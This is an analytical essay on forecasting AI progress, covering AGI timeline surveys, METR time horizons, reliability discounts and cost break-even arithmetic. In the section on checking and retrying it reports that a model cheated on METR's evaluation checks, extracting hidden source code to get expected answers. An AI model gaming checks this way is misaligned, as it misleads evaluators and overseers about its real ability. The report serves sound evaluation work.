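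A looser definition produces much earlier forecasts. In October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-educated person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said it already exists and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The sample is small, but those two groups make up 47% of respondents, and their dates are much earlier than a median of 2042.

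### How earlier forecasts fared

Forecasts of benchmark results have mostly been too low. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In a forecasting tournament that began in 2022, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). The tournament had 172 questions, so even a well-calibrated group would probably have had a few surprises. But later misses were also underestimates. LEAP's median forecast for 2026 was a score of 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, and GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

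In April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel to forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success that any model would reach by the end of the year. The best published figure was then 1.5 hours. Experts expected 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. METR had tested that model in March, so the panel's starting figure was already out of date when the survey began. The forecasts look like an underestimate of progress partly because the panel didn't know how far the technology had already come.

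The panel's longer forecast is harder to defend. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 means doubling about every seven months, close to METR's long-run trend. But the experts' median for reaching eight hours was 2030, which implies at least 29 months per doubling after 2026. The two medians need not come from the same person, but the experts as a group seem to have expected the trend to continue through 2026 and then slow to about a quarter of its speed.

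In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon at 50% success, but she revised that forecast less than two months later. By then, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks in METR's collection that would take a person more than eight hours, at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. A five-hour horizon must double 2.3 times to reach 24 hours and 4.3 times to reach 100 hours, so her revised guess implies that progress in 2026 would be about 1.9 times as fast as she first expected. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's estimate for Anthropic was well above that.

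In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues graded the *AI 2027* scenario and found that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of its pace, depending on the measures and how they combined them. At 75%, a year of the scenario takes 16 months. The worst miss was the prediction that AI would become much more prominent in people's minds. The survey chosen to measure this showed no progress, although the forecasters wonder whether they picked a poor measure. They also expected China to merge its AI projects by mid-2026 and make acquiring chips a national priority, but saw no sign of either.

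By November, the same group calculated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. This is compatible with the August grade, which covered many measures instead of just this one. But the speed-up had been well behind the scenario in August, and such a large change in three months shows how little anyone knew about it.

AI Futures Project's dates have moved both later and earlier. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*, largely because it predicted less help from AI along the way. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Lifland's median for a superhuman researcher was about 2030 before METR's assessment and 2027 after it. It is good for forecasters to change their minds,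 but someone who adopts the latest date should expect it to move by a year or more within months.

Far fewer forecasts of everyday use and economic effect have been scored, mostly because few have come due. LEAP's median expert expects generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030. Even the starting point is unclear, because the organisers showed panelists a figure of 2% for 2024 and a later version of the same research gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%. Benchmark questions usually resolve within a year or two, so the published record overrepresents the area in which AI has improved fastest.

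### Should dates for broad ability move earlier?

Forecasters have tended to underestimate progress on benchmarks, which is some reason to expect broad ability sooner than they predict. The models that beat their forecasts in mathematics and programming are also the ones that firms try out on legal and financial work. Researchers have also kept moving their dates earlier. AI Impacts' date for machines that can do every task was 2061 in 2016, about 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. If a group uses its information well, nobody should be able to predict which way it will revise next. If either direction were equally likely, three revisions towards earlier dates would happen by chance one time in eight, so this is mild evidence that researchers react too slowly.

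These misses are weaker grounds for correcting AGI forecasts than they may seem, because nearly all of them come from work that a computer can check, and developers train hard on such work once a benchmark exists. A forecast for "every occupation" depends on the slowest fields, and a surprise in competitive programming is very little evidence about those. An expert who expected 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro and AGI in 2050 may have been wrong about programming but not have based the AGI date on it.

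LEAP's experts seem either to have reasoned this way or to have been slow to learn. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, their average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale, where 8 is a technology as important as electricity. No record can yet show which explanation is right, since, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out, experts have no track record on AGI itself.

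A full correction therefore seems justified for software and mathematics, but only a small one for broad ability. Correcting for a miss that a forecaster has already accounted for would count the miss twice, so the November dates from AI Futures need no further correction.

### Combining the forecasts

None of the four sources contains a forecast of when AI will match professionals in half of all fields of non-physical work. Estimating that date from them means converting their forecasts before combining them.

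On the previous section's bell curve of arrival dates, AI matches experts in 99% of fields 2.33 standard deviations after it matches them in half. If the standard deviation is four years, subtracting 9.3 years converts a date for "nearly every field" into a date for "half". This moves LEAP's date from 2050 to 2041 and AI Impacts' from 2042 to 2033, though the AI Impacts survey also counts physical tasks. The same subtraction would move the AI Futures date for all white-collar work from about the start of 2028 to late 2018. Those forecasters evidently expect the fields to arrive close together, so subtracting a few months makes more sense. Metaculus's date stays the same because its criteria, which include a Turing test and assembling a model car, don't correspond to occupations.

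| Source | Published date | Converted date | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures | About 2028 | 2027 | 25% |
| Metaculus | 2032 | 2032 | 20% |
| AI Impacts | 2042 | 2033 | 15% |
| LEAP | 2050 | 2041 | 40% |

The weights should reflect past accuracy, but the record is too short to fix them precisely, and another forecaster could defend different ones. LEAP gets the most weight here, despite its low benchmark forecasts, because it combines many experts with people who have proved accurate on other subjects. AI Futures follows the evidence most closely but has changed its dates by years. AI Impacts gets the least weight because its answers are two years old.

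The weighted median is the date at which the weights, added up from the earliest date, pass 50%. The total reaches 25% in 2027, 45% in 2032 and 60% in 2033, so the median is 2033. The weighted mean is mid-2034. If removing LEAP's condition that AGI arrives before 2100 moved its date seven years later, the mean would move by almost three years and the median would not change. That stability is the main reason to prefer the median when one source may have misread the question.

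The correction for bias comes last. If progress runs k times as fast as forecasters expect,

corrected date = today + (forecast date − today) ÷ k

The start of 2033 is 6.1 years from December 2026. Dividing that by 1.9, the k implied by Cotra's revised guess, would give early 2030. Dividing it by about 0.8, the k for *AI 2027*, would give mid-2034. A k of 1.2 seems reasonable for a question about half of all fields, many of them outside software, and it gives the start of 2032.

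A central date alone doesn't show how uncertain a forecast is. Across LEAP's questions, Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variation in forecasts and each expert's own uncertainty for the other 49%. The full spread is therefore about √2 ≈ 1.4 times as wide as the spread of the experts' medians. For planning around a particular year, a weighted average of the sources' probabilities for that year is more useful than the central date. If AI Futures gave a 60% chance that AI matches professionals in half the fields by the end of 2027, and the other three sources gave 10% each, the weighted average would be 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 10% ≈ 23%, even though the central date is more than four years later.

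## Discounting for reliability

A forecast date for expert-level ability depends on how often the system has to succeed, and METR's best-known figures use a 50% success rate. Human experts make mistakes too, so the fair standard is the professional's own success rate. If an accountant gets 98% of monthly reports right, a system that gets 50% right can replace the accountant only if someone who knows accounting checks every report. The reliability discount accounts for the difference between the success rate used to measure the ability and the rate the job requires.

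### One success or eight in a row

Suppose a system succeeds on a task with probability p, and its attempts are independent. Then

chance of at least one success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^k

chance of success in all k tries = p^k

If a system has a 90% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt, it is practically certain to succeed at least once in eight attempts, but has only a 43% chance of succeeding all eight times. If its chance on each attempt is 50%, those probabilities are 99.6% and 0.4%.

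One success is enough when someone can recognise a good result and discard the rest. A system that finds a proof in only 5% of attempts has a 92% chance of finding one in 50 attempts, and a computer can check them all. But a customer-service system that handles refunds has to get each one right, because customers receive whatever it does. To have a 90% chance of handling 20 refunds without an error, it needs a 99.5% success rate on each.

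*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced the stricter measure for AI agents, called pass^k. In the test, a language model plays a customer, and the agent has to help while following the company's rules. The score depends on whether the database ends up in the correct state. GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks, and it succeeded in all eight attempts on fewer than 25% of the retail tasks. Those scores are two years old, but the measure is still in use. *SEATauBench* (2026), a version of the test in Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^k by the success rate on a single attempt to measure consistency.

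The formulas hold for a single task and can be very misleading when applied to an average over many tasks. The table compares two imaginary systems that both succeed in 70% of attempts. The even system has a 70% chance on every task. The patchy system always succeeds on 60% of tasks, always fails on 20%, and has a 50% chance on the remaining 20%.

| | Even system | Patchy system |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one attempt | 70% | 70% |
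| At least one success in eight | 99.99% | 80% |
| Success in all eight | 6% | 60% |
| Consistency (all eight ÷ one attempt) | 8% | 86% |

Retrying makes a system nearly perfect if its failures are spread evenly across tasks, but helps much less if they are concentrated in certain tasks. The system with concentrated failures is more useful in a job, provided its manager knows which tasks not to give it.

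Current models seem closer to the patchy system. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data on 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). They observed, as cited in Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), that a model's repeated runs on a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. The choice of measure still matters a great deal on hard tasks. Cotra noted that Claude Opus 4.6 solved most of METR's longest tasks at least sometimes but only a few reliably.

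### A constant failure rate

Toby Ord proposed a simple way to get from one success rate to another in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He assumed that a task consists of a series of steps, any of which can end the attempt, and that longer tasks have proportionally more of them. If the risk per minute of human work is constant, the success rate falls the way a radioactive sample decays:

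p(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

where t is the time a skilled person needs and T50 is the 50% horizon, which acts as a half-life. The horizon at any other success rate q is then

Tq = T50 × log2(1/q)

For 80% the logarithm is 0.32, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. For 99% it is 0.0145, or 1/69, because a worker who gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of getting through 69 steps. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 5 hours and a 99% horizon of 14 minutes.

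METR's estimates provide a test of the model, because METR fits a curve that gives both horizons.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon (METR) | 80% horizon (constant failure rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | 37 seconds | 77 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 1 h 33 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 4 h 40 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | At least 5 h 9 min |

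Assuming a constant failure rate gives too optimistic an 80% horizon for all four models. METR's 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon for Mythos Preview, a sixth for GPT-4, an eleventh for Opus 4.5 and a fourteenth for Opus 4.6.

The individual ratios are uncertain. METR later lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 to about 12 hours. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives an upper limit of more than 20 hours for Opus 4.5, which METR attributed to limited data. In the enlarged collection of January 2026, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. If its estimates for the others were twice the true times, the 50% horizon of Mythos Preview would be 8 hours, and an 80% horizon of 3 hours would be slightly better than the constant rate predicts. But errors in the estimates for day-long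 tasks can't explain why METR also found a factor of roughly five in its first paper, when the best model's horizon was about 50 minutes.

### Why the gap is wider than the model predicts

One explanation is that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on, perhaps because an agent that has survived the early steps has understood the problem. In early 2026, Fergus Hamilton fitted curves of the form

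p(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^κ)

where κ = 1 gives the constant rate and a lower κ means that the risk declines. According to Zhao, Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, and in February Ord withdrew his hypothesis of a constant rate. At those values, the 80% horizon is 15% to 28% of the 50% horizon, which fits METR's figures better. Hamilton put κ for humans at about 0.37. On a task ten times as long as the 50% horizon, the constant rate gives a 0.1% chance of success, a κ of 0.75 gives 2%, and the human value gives 20%. A person and a model with the same 50% horizon are therefore far from interchangeable on long projects.

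Zhao argues that these curves cannot show whether the risk of failure declines within a task, because differences between tasks produce the same shape. Suppose the failure rate is constant within every task, but half the tasks are easy, with a half-life of 64 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 4 hours. The success rate over all tasks falls to 80% at 2.7 hours and to 50% at about 12 hours. The 80% horizon is then 22% of the 50% horizon, even though the risk never declines within a task.

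Repeated runs help separate the two explanations. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard and the failure rate were constant, the 50% horizon for four successes in a row would be a quarter of the ordinary one. Zhao cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría in which the horizon shrank by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4 on average, so a 16-hour horizon would drop to just under 7 hours. Zhao finds no evidence that the risk of failure declines within a task. For five leading models in METR's older data, the results even suggest that the risk rises, as it would if errors compounded. That result depends on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, and in the newer data it disappears for all ten leading models when Zhao uses only tasks with measured human times.

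The direction of the risk is still unsettled, but the differences between tasks are real and matter more in practice. At 2.7 hours, the system in the example succeeds on 97% of the easy tasks and 63% of the hard ones. An employer who can tell which tasks are easy can hand those to the system now.

### From a success rate to a delay

The gap between the two horizons has not closed as models have improved. From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon grew at least 240-fold and the 80% horizon about 300-fold. Witkin, although very critical of METR's chart, also notes that models have improved at a similar rate on both. If the horizons keep growing together, a stricter success rate pushes the date back by a fixed amount:

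delay = doubling time × log2(T50 ÷ Tq)

The table applies this to a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months. It compares Ord's constant rate with METR's S-shaped curve, with the slope set so that the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon (β ≈ 0.86).

| Required success rate | Horizon, constant rate | Delay | Horizon, METR's curve | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 h 9 min | 6 months | 3 h 12 min | 8 months |
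| 90% | 2 h 26 min | 10 months | 1 h 15 min | 13 months |
| 95% | 1 h 11 min | 14 months | 31 min | 18 months |
| 99% | 14 min | 22 months | 5 min | 28 months |

If the best model's 50% horizon reaches one working month in March 2027, as on the fast trend, then on METR's curve the 80% horizon reaches that length in November 2027 and the 99% horizon in mid-2029. These delays are twice as long in a field where horizons take twice as long to double. A forecast that already uses an 80% horizon needs only the remaining delay added, which on the fast trend is 20 months for a job that requires 99% reliability.

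The bottom row is extrapolated, because a few broken tasks are enough to put a measured score of 99% out of reach. Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all nearly equally hard for AI. A model's success rate therefore changes little over that range, so it is hard to tell whether it drops below 99% at 5 minutes or at 20.

### Reliability as more than a success rate

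In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues borrow their definitions of reliability from industries in which failures can kill people. *Consistency* means that a system behaves the same way each time it runs under identical conditions. *Robustness* concerns whether performance declines gradually or collapses when conditions change. *Predictability* means that the system can recognise when it is likely to fail. *Safety* depends on how severe the consequences of failure are.

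A high average score does not guarantee reliability. An agent might book flights correctly in 95% of tests but fail completely after the airline renames a button, which would make it accurate and consistent but not robust. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues argue that improving capability doesn't automatically improve reliability, and they want evaluators to measure the two separately.

METR's horizons have grown in parallel, which is evidence that models have become more dependable on tasks of any given length. GPT-4 had almost no chance of completing a two-hour task that Mythos Preview should now complete more than 80% of the time. But an 80% horizon is an average over different tasks, so it doesn't show how consistent a model is on any one of them. It also isn't evidence about robustness or predictability, because METR's tests don't disturb the conditions halfway through or reward a model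 for reporting that it is stuck. Forecasters have no good reason to assume that robustness and predictability have improved as fast as accuracy.

### Which errors matter

How much reliability a job needs depends on what an error costs. Suppose a correct result is worth one unit, and an error that nobody catches costs c units. Using the system without checks pays off only if

p > c ÷ (1 + c)

If an error does as much harm as a success does good, the threshold is a 50% success rate. It rises to 90% if an error does nine times as much harm, and to 99% if it does 99 times as much. An editor loses only a few seconds on a weak headline suggestion, so even a 20% success rate can be useful there. A payment to the wrong account may be impossible to recover.

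Errors have a low c if people notice them in time to undo them. Few of METR's original tasks penalize mistakes, so its time horizons probably overstate how well models would do on work where one wrong command can delete a client's records.

Hidden errors do more harm than visible ones. A program crash is obvious, but a wrong figure on page 30 of a report can reach a client unnoticed. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work by the company's agents that appears finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. The card games that Opus 4.6 built for a METR staff member also had hidden faults.

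The discount can be much smaller for a system that can identify the tasks it is likely to get wrong. For example, a system might get 80 of 100 tasks right. If it hands 25 tasks back to a person, including 15 of the 20 it would have got wrong, it gets 70 of the remaining 75 right, or 93%. If it picked the 25 at random, it would still get only 80% of the rest right. On METR's curve, the difference between 80% and 93% corresponds to about seven months of progress.

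### Checking and retrying

Defenders of current systems reply that users can reject a first attempt and try again. If a check recognises good work and attempts are independent, a system with a 50% success rate reaches 97% in five tries. Checks during the job are even more effective. Suppose a 16-hour job consists of eight equal parts, and the model has a 50% chance of completing the whole job without an error. If its failure rate is constant, it completes each part 92% of the time. Checking only at the end and allowing one retry of the whole job raises the chance of success to 75%, while checking after every part and allowing one retry of each raises it to about 95%.

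Cotra takes this idea much further. She observes that a month-long software project is easier to divide than an hour of debugging, and that most very long projects may be collections of tasks lasting a few weeks. Agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might then make progress on projects of any size, with some managing the others. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

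The reply is strong in programming, but it depends on having a check that is good, quick and affordable. If a check passes all correct work and also a share f of wrong work, and the system tries again until something passes, then

share of accepted work that is correct = p ÷ (p + (1 − p)f)

With p = 0.5 and f = 10%, the result is 91%, and extra attempts will not raise it. If p is 0.1, it drops to 53%, so retrying is least reliable on the hardest tasks, where the system needs it most.

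Models can also learn to cheat on the check. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts. In the formula, cheating raises f, because the model has designed its wrong answers to pass the check.

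Retrying has other limits. If a model fails a task for the same reason every time, the eighth attempt is no better than the first, and the high share of unanimous runs in METR's data suggests that this is common. Some actions, such as sending an email to a client, can't be undone and tried again. On a yes-or-no question, a user who can't check the answers can take the majority of three. If the attempts are independent, this raises a 70% success rate to 78% but lowers a 40% rate to 35%.

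Much professional work is hard to check. Lee points out that people may disagree about whether a job was done well even after it is finished. Checking a legal opinion or a company strategy takes nearly as much expertise as writing one, so an expert is still needed. METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that models designed, and a hundred more attempts would mainly have given them more designs to read. It seems reasonable to apply little or no delay to proofs that a computer can verify and code with thorough tests, and the full delay to advice, planning and teaching.

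## Discounting for cost

People must be paid to review an AI system's work and redo its failures, so a system that can do a job may still cost more to use than an expert. The cost discount accounts for the delay until using the system is cheaper than paying the expert.

### The break-even rule

Suppose an AI attempt costs c, an expert's review of the result costs r, and the expert would charge H to do the whole job alone. The attempt succeeds with probability p. If the expert redoes every failed job from scratch, then

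expected cost = c + r + (1 − p)H

This is less than H only if

p > (c + r) ÷ H

If running the system costs c = $20, reviewing its work costs r = $100, and having an expert do the job costs H = $400, the system has to succeed more than 30% of the time to save money. At a 70% success rate, the job costs 20 + 100 + 0.3 × 400 = $240 on average. A free model would lower the required success rate only to 25%, because review accounts for most of the $120 spent before any expert is needed.

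Reviewers also miss things. If they pass a share f of the failures, and each one that gets through does damage D, then

expected cost = c + r + (1 − p)[(1 − f)H + fD]

If the reviewer misses one failure in ten and each missed failure costs $5,000, the expected cost rises from $240 to $378 and the saving falls from $160 to $22.

The damage figure is usually a guess. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, therefore recommends reporting the damage at which the saving disappears, so readers can compare it with their own stakes. In this example, the saving before damage is $172 and 3% of jobs contain a missed failure, so the threshold is 172 ÷ 0.03 ≈ $5,700. This assumes the expert never makes such an error. If the expert makes one in every 100 jobs, the AI route adds 2.27 errors per 100 jobs, and the threshold rises to about $7,600.

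Better models reduce review time more slowly than one might expect. Lijo treats checking as a search in which the chance of having found an error rises steadily the longer someone looks. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, a tenfold fall in the model's error rate saves a sensible reviewer less than 12 minutes per job. In Lijo's example, a missed error takes ten hours to undo, so a reviewer should stop checking drafts only once fewer than 0.85% of them are wrong. To show that a model is that good, an auditor would have to check 352 drafts in a row without finding an error. Lijo acknowledges that the exact figures depend on the assumed search pattern.

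Reviewers who trust a model too much save time and let more errors through. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer checking figures in short financial briefs. When told that the drafts' error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures than when it knew the true rate, and it passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs rather than none. This was one experiment on one model, and human reviewers may behave differently.

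### GDPval's hundredfold claim

When OpenAI announced GDPval, it claimed that models could complete the tasks "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts". The comparison is between an expert's hours and wages and the model's running time and computing bill. It leaves out the time people spend overseeing the model and fitting its output into the rest of their work.

The GDPval paper contains a much more cautious calculation using the break-even formula. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that an expert takes 404 minutes and costs $361 per task, while reviewing a model's attempt takes 109 minutes and costs $86. The table shows the expert's cost divided by the cost of using each model, so a figure below 1 means the model makes the work more expensive.

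| Model | Success rate | No review | One try, then the expert redoes failures | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

GPT-5 cost about $0.76 per task to run, so its break-even success rate is 86.76 ÷ 361 ≈ 24%. GPT-4o is by far the cheapest model when review is excluded, but it fails too often to save any money. GPT-5's speed gain drops from 90 times to 1.12 times with one try and 1.39 times with repeated tries.

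If an expert reviewed everything, even a perfect GPT-5 would have cut costs by a factor of only 4.2. Lijo calculates a limit of 3.6 for speed. Newer models can get closer to these limits. Assuming each attempt costs $5 and reviewers accept 85% of attempts, roughly GPT-5.5's win-plus-tie rate, the average task would cost about $145, including $86 for review. Having the expert do the task would cost about 2.5 times as much.

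The paper's estimates are probably too pessimistic in some ways. Patwardhan and colleagues use median wages, although their experts were unusually experienced, and they don't count the time supervisors spend reviewing human work. They also assume the expert discards a failed attempt, though many failed attempts need only repairs.

The savings estimates leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, so they are too high on this count. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud, which is a little under 2% of all tasks. With one try, GPT-5 saved about $54 per task. If reviewers missed one catastrophic result in ten, that saving would disappear once each miss cost about $30,000, and a wrong diagnosis can easily cost more.

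### What record results cost

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 68 problems associated with Paul Erdős, all unsolved when Epoch AI chose them in August. A model gets one attempt at each problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours, and must submit a proof that a computer can verify. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and four other models solved none. Astra's successful attempts cost $218 and $247, but the whole run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution.

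Epoch AI then gave Astra larger budgets and more attempts, and it solved three more problems. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or $44,000 per solved problem, although no single solution cost more than $1,384. A buyer who doesn't know in advance which problems a model can solve has to pay for the failures too. OpenAI's figure of $2,000 for ten open problems may look low because it leaves out failed attempts.

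By 29 October, 17 of the problems had been solved, by AI or by people, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs. Within two months, a forecaster could have truthfully reported that AI solved 3% of these problems at $300 each, that one model solved 7% with a much larger budget, or that AI and human mathematicians together had solved 25%. The forecast "AI will solve 5% of them by November" would be correct only without the $300 limit.

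Small improvements in score have sometimes required enormous increases in spending. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on a set of visual puzzles at $26 per task and 87.5% at $4,560. The higher score cost about 175 times as much per task for a gain of about 12 points. People solved the same puzzles for roughly $5 each. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, *ARC Prize 2025 Results & Analysis* (Knoop, 2025) lists scores of 24% at $0.20 per task, 37.6% at $2.20 and 54% at $30.

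A higher score does not always cost more. On ARC-AGI-3, with the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% for $38,166 at low reasoning effort and 62.7% for $26,098 at maximum effort. The extra reasoning probably saved money by avoiding wasted moves. With the harness that preserved its reasoning, Astra scored 99.9% for $18,817. The test set has 55 games, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, so that run cost about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid human players about $12.78 per game attempted and another $5 per game completed. Astra's best run therefore cost about 19 times as much per game as paying a person who completed it.

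Record scores and affordable scores need separate forecasts because a developer can set a record with a better model or simply by spending more, while an affordable score requires the cost per task to fall below a set limit. Opus 4.8 exceeded ARC Prize's $10,000 testing limit when it took the test earlier in 2026. If a forecasting question had kept that limit, Astra's 99.9% would not have counted.

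### How fast prices fall

A buyer can sometimes cut costs immediately by choosing another model. *PCF All The Way Down* (2026), a paper that itemises the AI work behind it, gives list prices for three current models. Suppose an agent reads a million new tokens, rereads ten million stored ones at a discount and writes 200,000. At those prices, ignoring storage charges, the work costs $30 with GPT-6 Astra, $10 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $6 with GPT-6 Sol. The cheaper models help only if they can do the job, so a forecaster also needs to know how quickly the price of a given level of ability falls.

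Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell by more than a factor of ten between April 2023 and March 2025. The underlying estimates range from a 9-fold to a 900-fold drop per year, depending on the level of performance. But newer models often use many more tokens for the same task, so the price per token can fall much faster than the cost of completing the task.

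Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of running whole benchmarks instead. They found that a fixed level of performance became 5 to 10 times cheaper each year between April 2024 and November 2025. Better algorithms contributed about a factor of three, and cheaper hardware and stronger competition contributed the rest. The algorithmic factor is uncertain, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8 for one of the benchmarks. On a set of graduate-level science questions, prices fell 31-fold a year among the models with the highest scores and 1.7-fold a year among those with the lowest.

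Over the same period, the cost of running the best models rose by 3 to 18 times a year, because developers built larger models that reasoned at greater length. About half of the measured progress on the science questions coincided with higher spending. Gundlach and colleagues found that a given ability gets cheaper every year, even though the newest ability keeps getting more expensive.

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) finds a much slower decline. Zhu's index, which compares posted per-token prices with model ability across the whole market, fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. It did not fall in the first seven months of 2026, though the margin of error is wide. The data don't establish whether the price of completed tasks fell, because Zhu had only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses and had to apply it to earlier months. Zhu also cites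 an estimate by Emberson and Roodman that the cost of completing tasks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, but says the index cannot test it.

The estimates disagree partly because they follow different buyers. Gundlach and colleagues mostly follow a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough, while Zhu's index covers the full range of models on sale. The switching buyer is the better guide to when automation becomes affordable, since a firm deciding whether to replace expensive work has a strong reason to switch. But Zhu's flat figures for 2026 are a good reason not to assume the fastest rates.

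Toby Ord doubts that falling prices will remove the problem. A developer pays for training once and can spread that cost over millions of users, but pays for inference (running the model) every time someone uses the model. He expects a significant and persistent economic burden as progress comes more from longer reasoning and less from larger training runs. He also thinks reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to turn extra computing into ability. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts much of this analysis but argues that the cost of reaching any particular level of ability falls rapidly. It adds that the data on reinforcement learning are thin and that the method has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models.

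Higher running costs don't necessarily mean worse value either. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research points out that models use more computing partly because they now complete larger tasks. A job that costs ten times as much to run but replaces ten times as much human work is no worse value. In a separate analysis, Redwood Research estimates that leading models cost roughly 3% as much as people on tasks at their 50% time horizon, and that this share hasn't risen as models have improved.

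If that 3% holds for professional work generally, computing costs alone will rarely delay automation. In the break-even rule, c would be $12 for a $400 job, far less than the cost of the review. The cost burden Ord describes seems real for record results, but temporary for any particular ability.

### From a cost gap to a delay

Rearranging the break-even rule gives the most that a buyer can afford to pay for one attempt:

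highest affordable c = pH − r

For the $400 job with a 70% success rate and a $100 review, that is $180. If an attempt costs more, and the price of the same ability falls by a factor of k each year, then

delay in months = 12 × ln(c ÷ (pH − r)) ÷ ln(k)

An attempt that costs $1,800 is ten times too expensive. The table shows how long it takes to close a tenfold gap and a hundredfold gap at each published rate.

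| Annual fall in price | Basis | Tenfold gap | Hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | Cost of completed tasks (Emberson and Roodman) | 11 months | 22 months |
| 10-fold | Upper estimate for fixed performance (Gundlach and colleagues) | 12 months | 24 months |
| 5-fold | Lower estimate for fixed performance (Gundlach and colleagues) | 17 months | 34 months |
| 3-fold | Better algorithms alone (Gundlach and colleagues) | 25 months | 50 months |
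| 1.7-fold | Price per token across the market (Zhu) | 54 months | 108 months |

A fivefold fall in cost each year seems a sensible central assumption for an ability that has only just appeared. At that rate, Astra's 19-fold cost disadvantage on ARC-AGI-3 disappears after about 22 months, in July 2028. AI has unusual difficulty competing on cost in these games because people finish them quickly and for little money. The delay before AI matches people on cost is likely to be longest for work of that kind and shortest for long, well-paid projects.

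Cheaper computing can't make the system worth using if pH, the average saving on expert work, is no larger than r, the cost of review. With a 20% success rate, a $400 job saves $80 of the expert's work on average, less than the $100 review, so the system loses money even if it runs for free. In that case, the forecaster has to project a higher success rate or a cheaper review. A forecast that already requires 90% reliability should also use p = 0.9 here, which raises the highest affordable price from $180 to $260.

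### When computing capacity runs out

A single firm can usually buy as much computing as it wants at the going price, but a forecast for the whole economy must also account for whether enough chips will exist. *The finances of AI*, an Epoch AI page, summarises an October 2026 estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on leading models, or billions on efficient open models.

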